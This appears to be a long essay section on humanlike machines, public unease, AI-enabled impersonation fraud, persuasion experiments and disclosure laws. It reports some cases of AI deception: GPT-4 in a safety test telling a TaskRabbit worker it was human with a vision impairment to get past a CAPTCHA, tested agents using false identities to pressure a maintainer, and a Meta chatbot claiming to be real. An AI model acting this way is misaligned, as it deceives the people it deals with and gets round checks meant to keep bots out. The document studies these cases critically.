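Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler came closer to the situation in an imitation test. In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (2017), 92 people in virtual-reality headsets watched the same recorded scene, in which two digital characters had an emotional conversation and showed empathy. Stein and Ohler told some participants that people controlled the characters and others that a computer did. They also varied whether participants were told that the characters were following a script or acting on their own.

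People who believed they were watching artificial intelligences that acted on their own found the scene eeriest. They didn't rate the characters as any more humanlike or less attractive than the other groups did, so appearance can't explain the difference. With about 23 people in each of the four groups, the experiment can't measure the size of the effect very precisely. But it isolates the effect of belief better than the Delta-Cray experiment does, because only the supposed source of the behaviour differed between groups.

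This explains the reaction to Mori's artificial hand. Empathy is ordinary in a person, so someone who thinks a person is speaking has no reason to be disturbed by it. The same words become strange when a program seems to have produced them itself, without a script.

### An android as an impostor

Researchers have also measured reactions other than unease. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) applied an idea from research on groups of people, which is that members like to know what makes their group different and become hostile when another group is too similar. If people think of humans as a group, a machine that closely resembles humans threatens what makes them special.

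In their first study, 182 participants each saw photographs of one robot, which was either plainly mechanical (such as a wheeled vehicle), a humanoid with a head and limbs but obvious machinery, or an android built to look exactly like a person. Participants then rated their agreement with four statements: that the robot lessened the value of human existence, that it could damage relations between people, that someone could easily use it for evil, and that it would soon control humans. The scale ran from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), with 4 as neutral.

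In the second study, 51 psychology students, nearly all of them women, judged all three kinds of robot. They also rated how much each kind blurred the line between people and machines. Androids scored 4.47, humanoids 2.72 and mechanical robots 1.73. *I, Robot* (Müller, Gao and colleagues, 2020) repeated the procedure with students in the Netherlands and found much the same pattern. The table gives the average scores for damage to humans and their identity.

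| Study | Participants | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari and colleagues, first study | 182 | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Ferrari and colleagues, second study | 51 | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| Müller and colleagues, first study | 55 | 2.02 | 2.56 | 4.12 |

Androids got the worst ratings every time. But the neutral score was 4, so people in the largest study mostly disagreed that even androids would do this damage, and the students were about neutral. Androids seemed more threatening than a wheeled vehicle, but these ratings don't show that people found them a serious threat.

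Ferrari and colleagues argue that androids seem harmful because they blur the line between humans and machines. When the researchers controlled for how much people thought each robot blurred that line, the gap in damage scores between the kinds of robot shrank but did not disappear. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the same people gave both ratings in the same session. Someone who already found androids sinister might have agreed with anything bad about them, including that they blur the line.

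The researchers also asked whether the robots seemed to have minds. The answers did not explain the damage scores in the first Italian study, although they should have if the unease Gray and Wegner measured and the threat Ferrari and colleagues measured were the same. Müller and colleagues found that seeing a mind in a robot was associated with thinking it harmful, but mostly did not explain why androids blurred the line. So a machine may seem threatening because it looks human, because it seems to think or feel, or both.

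Ferrari and colleagues' comparison of androids with impostors also applies to chatbots, though results from photographs may not, because a chatbot has no body to mistake for a person's. They define an impostor as someone who claims to belong to a group without meeting its conditions, such as a professed vegetarian who eats meat. An android that nobody recognises as a machine could pass as human in much the same way, and so could a chatbot with a persona prompt.

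### Machines that disobey or outperform us

People may also fear a machine, whatever it looks like, because they think it could harm them. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing tasks. They told some participants that the robots acted autonomously and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only follow commands.

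Participants who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and also to human identity. They also had a worse opinion of robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Worries about jobs, resources and safety often explained this opposition better than worries about identity did. However, the description combined autonomy with disobedience, so participants may have been reacting partly to the disobedience. Few people would mind a robot vacuum cleaner that merely decides for itself which room to clean.

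An earlier experiment by Yogeeswaran, Złotowski, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues suggests that people are more worried by a machine that looks human if it might also replace them. Participants who learned that the new robots could outperform people at mental and physical tasks found an android more threatening than a humanoid. When participants were told nothing about the robots' abilities, it made no significant difference which robot they saw.

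A person can therefore find a machine creepy without thinking that it blurs any boundaries, or think it blurs them without expecting it to hurt anyone. A wax figure can be creepy but harmless. Calculators did something that only people had been able to do, yet people weren't afraid of them. A missile might kill thousands without raising any doubts about human uniqueness. Ferrari and colleagues' damage scale mixes threats to human uniqueness with threats of harm, since one of its statements is about the value of human existence and another is about robots taking control. They acknowledge this but say the results were similar for each statement.

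### Why the ratings do not measure danger

All these experiments measured what people felt or believed. None checked whether the machines that got worse ratings were more likely to hurt anyone. In some cases that question wouldn't make sense; the Delta-Cray, for example, did not exist. The androids in the photographs included a copy of a Danish professor that mostly sat in a chair while someone operated it remotely, so a heavy wheeled robot might have been more likely to hurt someone.

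Unease would be useful evidence of danger only if dangerous machines caused more of it than harmless ones, and there is little reason to expect that. The program that designed nerve agents has no face and expresses no emotions, so it would presumably cause about as little unease as a spreadsheet. A clumsy android receptionist would cause much more.

The beliefs about harm are a little different, because people can have good reasons for them. One statement in Ferrari and colleagues' scale was that someone could easily use the robot for evil, for example to fool people, which is more or less Dennett's argument about counterfeit people. This may well be true of androids, but a rating of 5 from a psychology student doesn't make it true. The ratings are better evidence of what the public will accept, which matters to companies and governments even when the public is mistaken.

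### When humanlikeness raises trust

Many experiments have found that people prefer humanlike machines. In *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (2021), Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch combined 78 studies with around 6,000 participants. Humanlike features had a moderately positive effect overall, but they did not make people feel safer or perform their tasks better. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite evidence that people vandalise humanlike robots less than machinelike ones and treat them less harshly.

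The humanlike features can be quite trivial. Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator for *The mind in the machine* (2014). Some had a car that could steer and control its speed by itself. Others had a car with the same abilities plus a human voice and the name Iris, and they trusted their car more.

People can trust even completely realistic generated faces more than real ones. Nightingale and Farid asked participants to rate the trustworthiness of faces from 1 to 7, without telling them which were generated. Generated faces averaged 4.82 and photographs of real people averaged 4.48. The difference is small, but if people simply feared artificial people, the generated faces should have scored lower.

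Some of this agrees with Mori. Most laboratory robots are moderately humanlike but obviously robots, which puts them on the first hill of his curve, and the generated faces may have reached the far side of the valley. But meeting a robot in person may also change people's reactions. Ferrari and colleagues mention a study in which 24 people met an android in person, and 45 of their 70 comments included something positive. People who see only a photograph can speculate about what an android might do, whereas someone who has met one may simply have enjoyed the encounter.

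People sometimes welcome emotional machines too. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study suggesting that empathy makes people more willing to accept a robot, and contrast it with Gray and Wegner's results. They suggest that people want a machine's behaviour to match its appearance. Another possible reason for the difference is that people like a machine to respond to their feelings, as an empathetic robot does, but not to feel hunger and fear of its own, as the Delta-Cray did.

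Crediting a machine with feelings doesn't always make it unpleasant. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that 67% of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT had at least some capacity for experience, and those who used it more credited it with more. The survey can't show whether use changed their minds or whether people inclined to see experience in ChatGPT were keener on chatbots to begin with, but evidently they were not unnerved enough to stop using it.

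### A machine that passes completely

On Mori's graph, a perfect imitation would be on the second peak, next to a healthy person, and would make nobody uneasy. The other explanations lead to the same prediction, because a machine can't violate someone's expectations about machines, or threaten the difference between machines and people, unless that person suspects it is a machine.

Unease is therefore a very poor sign of deception. People feel it around clumsy imitations, which are less likely to fool them anyway, but not around good ones. A swindler whose chatbot makes victims uncomfortable can rewrite its prompt to prevent this.

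Recent experiments with language models are consistent with this prediction, though they measured warmth rather than fear. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Participants described emotional situations in their lives and received sympathetic replies. A language model wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The advantage shrank when participants suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human had used AI to help.

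Tobias Kleinert and colleagues compared a model's answers with real people's in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026). In two experiments, 492 participants exchanged answers to personal questions with a partner, as strangers do when getting to know each other. When the topics were emotional and the partner was labelled human, participants felt closer to the model than to actual people, probably in part because the model revealed more about its life, which it had invented. Labelling the partner "AI" reduced this closeness.

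Both experiments show that belief about the speaker matters even when the words don't change, as it did in virtual reality. They also show why people who want to be liked or trusted would prefer to hide their use of a machine. But neither result shows that people find chatbots frightening. Someone may value sympathy less from a machine because it takes the machine no effort, just as a birthday card from a bank is less touching than one from a friend.

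### What people say in surveys

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. It found that 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or piece of text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. Their doubt is reasonable, given how people perform in experiments. Half of all respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

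Pew asked about things that people look at or read. For conversations, the software company Salesforce reported in 2024 that 72% of consumers thought it important to know whether they were communicating with an AI agent. Salesforce sells such agents, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the number. But it is easy to call something important in a survey, and the result doesn't show how many people would wait twenty minutes for a human, or stop talking to a helpful chatbot once they had seen the label.

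Older surveys about robots found that people's objections depended on the job. Ferrari and colleagues cite a European survey from 2012 in which 70% of respondents had a positive attitude to robots, but more than 60% thought it inappropriate to use them to care for children, elderly people or disabled people. In a Japanese study of 900 people who watched videos of humanoids and androids, many commented that such robots might serve evil purposes or threaten human relationships. Most people who worry about humanlike machines therefore seem to want them kept out of certain relationships, as Weizenbaum did, rather than rejected entirely.

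### When people find out

There is much less evidence about what happens after someone discovers that a trusted partner was a machine. Ferrari and colleagues note that groups usually react very harshly when they discover human impostors. In one study they cite, gay participants thought that a straight man who claimed to be gay blurred the boundaries of their group. If people treat machines the same way, a chatbot that has passed as human for months should provoke a stronger reaction than one that failed immediately.

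But the comparison is imperfect because a human impostor chooses to lie, whereas someone else usually decides that a chatbot should. The victim might be angry with the company or the swindler and feel nothing in particular about the program. Some people might be amused, or keep talking to it. Others might begin to suspect real strangers, the damage to trust that Dennett feared. Experiments that only change the label at the start can't distinguish these outcomes, because participants never discover that what they took for a person is a machine.

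Researchers could easily study how people react to learning that a machine has fooled them. Experiments that deceive participants normally end by telling them the truth, so researchers could then ask how they feel about the machine and the people who hid it, and test how readily they trust the next stranger. It would be harder to reproduce the stakes of deception outside the lab. A participant who has been fooled for fifteen minutes has lost very little, and may react quite differently from someone who has lost their savings or a long friendship.

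## Cases outside the laboratory, and whether hiding the machine causes the harm

Outside the laboratory, people have used AI to deceive others with much more at stake than in a fifteen-minute test with volunteers. The best-documented cases range from a university experiment in which nobody lost money to a fraud that cost an engineering firm US$25.6 million. Something was hidden in every case, but not always the same thing. Finding out whether hiding the machine caused the harm requires comparing these cases with experiments in which people knew they were dealing with a machine.

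### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. A poster who finds an argument convincing awards its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich answered posts there with comments written by language models, without telling the forum's members.

Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. The software posted the winner after a random delay, usually around fifteen minutes. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts, so that the reply could suit them. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.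 The Decoder reported a total of 1,783 comments.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the forum's moderators as saying that some of the accounts also had invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators told the forum about the experiment in late April 2025. The researchers had told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

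The experiment deceived the forum's users for about four months, and the harm to them was mostly a loss of trust. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University laboratory that studies online communities, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit considered suing. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university formally warned the lead researcher, and that the team apologised and promised not to publish the results or use the data again.

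In the draft, posters awarded deltas to 18% of the personalised comments and 17% of those written without personal details, compared with about 3% of ordinary users' comments. This comparison somewhat favours the machines, because ordinary comments include hasty ones and each machine comment was the best of sixteen. But even among individual regular users, the personalised comments would have ranked in the 99th percentile. The researchers also left out more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered, because those posts had since disappeared, and it is hard to say which way that biases the result. Giving a delta takes little effort, and it doesn't show that the poster still held the new opinion a week later.

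These results don't show that passing as human made the comments persuasive, because the researchers concealed the AI in every version and had no openly artificial comments for comparison. A third version used a model trained on the forum's successful comments to match the community's way of writing. It earned deltas only 9% of the time, half as often as the others, so sounding like a regular member evidently wasn't the main reason the comments persuaded people.

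It is also unclear how well the accounts passed. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts itself, though the order of events is not entirely clear.

Two readers who commented on Retraction Watch's article disagreed about whether it mattered that a program had written the comments. One said that the effect came from the words, whoever wrote them. The other said they were willing to change their mind online only because they believed they were talking to a person, and that nobody could persuade them if bots took over. Each is right about some of the comments. An argument that unequal pay would make physics teachers and English teachers resent each other is as good or bad as it would be from a person. But when someone says "I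 am a black man" and then gives his opinion of Black Lives Matter, his experience is part of the evidence, and the program that wrote this comment had no such experience. A human student who typed the same lie would have deceived people just as much. But hiding the machine made this lie possible, because a label saying that a program had written the comment would have exposed the biography as fiction.

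### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. He was suspicious at first (Fortune, 2024), but a video call with the finance chief and several other colleagues reassured him. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) quotes a police superintendent, Baron Chan, as saying that everyone else on the call was an impersonation. The fraudsters had used video and audio from YouTube to copy the real people.

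The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud about a week later, when he contacted head office, according to Business Insider. Police had made no arrests when they described the case that February. They told reporters that they had not seen a fake video conference of this kind in the city before, according to a South China Morning Post report in May. Arup confirmed that month that it was the victim.

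The Arup fraud, often cited to show what machines that pass as human can do, barely involved an imitation test. Police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the videos beforehand, and a prepared video can't answer an unexpected question. The employee was wrong about who was on the call. He would presumably have refused to send HK$200 million to a stranger, human or not, and he would have sent it just as readily to a skilled human mimic in a convincing mask. The software was useful to the fraudsters because it let them imitate several people at once, using material that anyone could download.

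The setting also made the deception much easier. Unlike an interrogator, the Arup employee wasn't looking for a machine. He thought he was in a meeting with his superiors, and people rarely check whether the others in a meeting are real.

### Voices of officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals had been impersonating senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials, or people who knew them. After a friendly conversation, the impersonator would suggest moving to another messaging platform and send a link that could give the criminals access to the target's accounts. They could then use the contacts they found there to pose as someone the next target trusted.

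The notice does not give the number of victims or their total losses. The FBI did not immediately respond when asked how many people had received the messages (Vicens, 2025, *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*).

A second warning, in December 2025, described impersonations of White House and cabinet officials and members of Congress going back to 2023. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025), once the impersonators had moved the conversation to an encrypted app, they chatted about current events, asked about US policy, proposed meetings with high-ranking officials, and requested personal documents or a wire transfer. The deception had therefore gone on for at least two years, not the few weeks that the first notice suggested. This doesn't prove that anyone had missed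 it at the time, but it does show that the date of the first warning is not a reliable guide to when the crimes began.

In July 2025 the US State Department told its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers. The attempts seem to have failed, and officials described them as not very sophisticated.

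Listeners are poor at recognising cloned voices, but they can follow the FBI's advice without being able to recognise one. The FBI tells people who get a call from someone claiming to be an official to find that official's number independently and call it. It also tells people to agree on a secret word with their families.

### Some human, or a particular one

That advice works because there is a real official to call. It would not have helped on r/ChangeMyView, where the trauma counsellor did not exist and so could not deny having written anything. Posing as a particular person and posing as an invented one need different defences. To impersonate the finance chief of Arup, a fraudster needs his face and voice, and one phone call can expose the fraud. An invented person has no face to copy and no friends who might notice a mistake, so the deceiver needs only a program that can keep up a plausible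 conversation, which is roughly what the imitation test measures.

The best-known case of a machine posing as a human, but not as a particular person, comes from a safety test. In March 2023 OpenAI described how testers from the Alignment Research Center had given GPT-4 a task that involved getting past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help. The worker asked, partly as a joke, whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

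The worker lost perhaps a few minutes. A researcher carried out the model's actions on the website, so the model was less independent than many retellings imply. The case became famous because nobody had told GPT-4 to give that answer. The Zurich bots deceived people because their operators wanted them to, whereas GPT-4 claimed to be human because it was useful for the task. That is closer to a machine passing as human on its own initiative, which would be a sign of planning and concealment.

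In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents being tested had used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who refused.

### What the fraud figures count

The most widely quoted official figures on internet crime in the United States come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2024 it received 859,532 complaints, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. About $670 million of that came from confidence and romance frauds, in which the fraudster poses as a friend, relative or lover.

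These figures cover every kind of internet crime, with or without AI, and come from complaints that people submit through a form on the centre's website. They leave out anyone who is too embarrassed to complain or who complains only to a bank. A complaint also counts as AI-assisted fraud only if the victim knows that AI was involved, and the better the imitation is, the less likely the victim is to know.

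Complaint figures can show that a problem exists, but they are almost useless for working out how good the machines are. Suppose that AI helps with 10,000 frauds in a year, that one victim in five complains, and that a quarter of those who complain realise that AI was involved. The official count would be 500. If voice clones improved until only a tenth of those who complain noticed them, the count would fall to 200, even though the number of frauds had not changed. The count can also be too high, because a victim may prefer to blame a convincing deepfake when the caller was a person putting on an accent.

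(Fraudsters have even impersonated the people who collect the complaints. A 2026 notice from the FBI warns of criminals who pose as staff handling complaints for the centre, promote themselves with AI-generated videos, and go after people who have already lost money once.)

News reports, too, leave out deceptions that nobody has discovered. The Arup fraud is famous because the company's employee found out. A chatbot that had posed as someone's online girlfriend for two years, and was still collecting money undetected, would not appear in any list of cases. A report of a single fraud also can't show whether a human fraudster would have done as well.

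One experiment, reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, compared human operators with a language model. Volunteers chatted with both for a week, in conversations modelled on romance fraud. They trusted the model more and complied with its request 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators. The experiment was very small, but it suggests that machines may make this kind of fraud more effective as well as cheaper.

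### Does a label weaken an argument?

If concealment causes the harm, people should be harder to influence once they know they are dealing with a machine. Several experiments have tested this by presenting people with arguments.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a short message, written by GPT-4o, in favour of a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The gain was about 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, and differed by only 0.11 points between the AI label and no label. Neither difference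 was statistically significant, even though the great majority of participants believed the label they saw.

Given the margins of error, an honest label might have reduced the message's effect by as much as 2.9 points, or three tenths, compared with a false claim of human authorship, and by as much as 1.7 points compared with saying nothing about authorship. So the experiment can't rule out a modest penalty, but a label is very unlikely to have removed most of these messages' influence. The messages were factual, though, and dealt with subjects that few people had strong feelings about. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to matter more for appeals designed to sound personal.

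A conversation might differ from a paragraph because it gives more opportunity to build trust. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or some other belief that experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief in a short chat. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and made the model's tone more humanlike for some. Confidence in the beliefs fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the others, and neither the description nor the tone made a significant difference.

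In comments at the end, 45% of the people who had been promised an expert clearly wrote as though they had talked to a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. This is about as direct a test of concealment as possible, and the researchers detected no effect from hiding the AI.

Other studies did find that people respond less favourably to messages they know came from AI. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, and another in which people liked GPT-3's vaccine messages less if they knew GPT-3 had written them. Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Someone can call an argument unconvincing because a machine wrote it and still move towards its conclusion. Gallegos and colleagues measured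 opinions before and after, which is a better way to find out whether a message changed people's minds. The difference in measurement doesn't explain every case, though. In one study in the survey, people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know which was which.

### Persuasive without passing

A machine may not have to pass as human to persuade people. In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people debated social and political questions for about ten minutes with either another participant or GPT-4. They learned who their opponent had been only at the end, after guessing. About three quarters of those who had debated GPT-4 guessed correctly. Yet when GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would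 end up agreeing more were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater about 64% of the time.

Without the personal facts, GPT-4 was not significantly better than a human opponent. The gap between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them was not quite significant either, so the study does not show that the facts made the difference. The paper originally said they did, and many people drew the same conclusion, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew the claim in September 2026 after correcting a calculation.

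Participants who believed they had debated an AI also moved further towards their opponent's view than those who believed they had debated a person. This may be evidence that concealment is counterproductive, perhaps because it is less embarrassing to give way to a computer. But Salvi and colleagues point out that participants may have made their guess after being persuaded. Someone who had just lost an argument badly might have concluded that only a machine could argue so well.

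*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It analysed 18,978 conversations in which humans or language models tried to persuade 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000. The leading language models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

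The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and did not ask them to guess, because most took part several times and the question might have affected their later conversations. The study therefore can't show directly whether belief in a human partner helped. But the machines did little to pass as human. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

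Hackenburg and colleagues then made some of the machines write at roughly human length and speed. Participants rated these machines 7.5 points out of 100 more humanlike, but they were 4.2 points less persuasive, and only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. They made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each kind of persuader was. The result shows that a propagandist who wants to change opinions may have to choose between passing as human and persuading, and could do better by choosing persuasion. Because the change affected information as well as humanlikeness, it doesn't show that seeming human is a disadvantage in itself.

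Another problem in these results is that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had made things up. A label wouldn't solve this, because someone who knows that a machine produced 37 claims in a quarter of an hour still has to check each one.

Among people whom the researchers questioned again, mostly about ten months later, the machines' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, a model increased donations to Save the Children about three times as much as canvassers did, compared with a conversation about something else. But participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus, and the difference had disappeared when they got another chance to donate some months later. This fading is reassuring about elections that are a year away, but less so about fraud, because a victim who changes his mind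 later has already lost the money.

All these experiments used arguments, which people can judge without knowing who made them. Sympathy and affection depend more on who is offering them. In the experiments by Rubin and Kleinert and their colleagues, people valued the same kind of words more, and felt closer to their partner, when they thought a person was writing. Someone who sends money to an online lover does so because of who they think the lover is, so hiding the machine probably matters much more there than in a debate about college athletes. Nobody seems to have tested this by trying the same romance fraud on all participants and telling half of them that a machine is writing. I expect that telling them would make the fraud fail in most cases, but probably not all.

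### Harm from machines that nobody hid

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities. He grew very attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he killed himself. The app displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up, and The New York Times reported that he knew the character was not a real person. His mother sued the company and Google, alleging that the company had designed the app to make children dependent on it, that some of its characters had claimed to be real people, and that one had claimed to be a licensed therapist. If so, the case involved some deception despite the reminder. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

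Nobody disputes that Adam Raine knew he was talking to a machine. He was a 16-year-old in California who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, came to confide in it about wanting to die, and killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help.

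These are allegations about two boys who were already in distress. Neither case can show what would have happened without the chatbot, just as the Arup case cannot show what a human impostor would have achieved. But if the families are right about the cause, the harm came from a warm, attentive program that was always available, and telling the boys it was a program would not have changed any of that.

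A third death shows that labelling a chatbot as AI can fail to protect the user. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose mind had been impaired since a stroke, chatted on Facebook Messenger with a flirtatious character that Meta had created. Reuters found that the conversation carried a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and died three days later. The false claim to be human probably did cause harm in this case, although the company had technically disclosed the truth.

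Most people who talk to chatbots come to no such harm, so researchers have looked for smaller effects in larger groups. In 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day, all of whom knew it was a machine. Those who used it most reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it, and less contact with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more. To find out whether heavier use causes these problems, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random and ensure that lonely people kept to the amount they were assigned.

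## Laws and safety rules that single out passing as human

A law against machines that pose as people is weak evidence that such machines do harm, because legislators can be wrong about what is dangerous. It is better evidence of what they feared, because they had to specify whom the law binds and what it forbids. Dennett wanted governments to ban counterfeit people outright, but most governments that have acted have adopted a disclosure rule, which requires someone to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Recently some have also restricted what a machine may do to people who already know it is a machine.

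### A red flag for machines

In 1865 the British Parliament required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a similar law for AI. His "Turing Red Flag law" would require designers to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and to have it identify itself at the start of any interaction.

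Walsh wanted the rule to cover more than chatbots. Self-driving cars would carry special plates or a flashing magenta light, so that a driver following one in fog would know it had radar and was unlikely to brake suddenly. He thought poker players would want to know if an opponent was a program that never got tired. The rule would also apply between machines, so that a car dealer's bot couldn't pose as a human to a bot you had sent to haggle. When Walsh asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was a computer, it replied, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." He didn't think this fooled many people, but he considered it a dangerous precedent.

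He admitted that the law would have drawbacks. A robot that seemed human might be a better companion for an elderly person, and the law would make imitation tests awkward to run. He also pointed out that the Victorian law had restricted cars more than safety required, partly to the benefit of the railways, and that Parliament withdrew it in 1896. His own law might also be withdrawn once people were used to AI.

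The red flag law of 1865 is a slightly odd model, because it wasn't meant to stop people from mistaking motor vehicles for horses. Walsh's other example fits better. In 2004 California restricted the public display of toy guns unless they were clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers would not mistake them for real ones. That mistake can get someone killed, and a disclosure rule likewise assumes that mistaking a machine for a human is itself dangerous.

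The idea that machines should be recognisable predates Walsh. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) quotes an earlier principle that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users of robots, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent".

### Google Duplex and California's bot law

In May 2018 Google played recordings of Duplex, a voice assistant, phoning a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm" like a person, and the staff who answered gave no sign of knowing they were talking to a machine. Nobody on the calls lost anything, but many commentators objected to the deception itself, and within days Google promised to add a disclosure. *Montreal AI Ethics Institute's Response to Scotland's AI Strategy* (2020) later used Duplex to illustrate the problem Walsh's law was meant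 to solve.

California passed a law on bots later that year, but not in response to Duplex. The bill's author had introduced it in February, when politicians were more worried about fake accounts in elections. The law took effect on 1 July 2019, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Forget About Fake News, How About Fake People?*, and applies only to online communication.

The law is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the user of the bot also means to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Duplex would probably have been legal, because it made its calls by phone rather than online and its requests for a table were real. A bot that posed as a rape victim to win an argument on Reddit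 would probably have been legal too, unless the argument was about how to vote.

In 2025 a California bill, AB 410, would have removed most of these conditions. It would have required any bot that a reasonable person could take for a human to disclose what it was at the start, answer truthfully when asked, and not try to mislead anyone about it. *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes Turing's test and says that five years earlier it would have been absurd to think a chatbot could pass. The committee thus treated passing as a reason to extend the law, though it was worried about manipulation and lost privacy, not superhuman intelligence.

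The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, argued that a rule covering harmless bots as well as deceptive ones would violate the constitutional right to free speech. The committee answered that a bot could still talk about anything as long as it told people it was a bot, and that American courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. It conceded that the objection might succeed where someone had carefully tuned a bot to express their own views. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) records that a committee held the bill back in August 2025.

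### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Under the European Union's rule, as given on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the company that supplies an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. The duty does not fall on the system's users, and the rule has no conditions about sales or votes.

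The provider doesn't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if that is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. This presumably exempts a chess program but not a shop's chatbot that answers messages as "Emma". After the San Diego results, a provider could hardly claim that a chatbot with a good persona was obviously artificial. The rule also exempts systems authorised by law for investigating crime, which might cover a police bot that poses as a teenager to catch predators.

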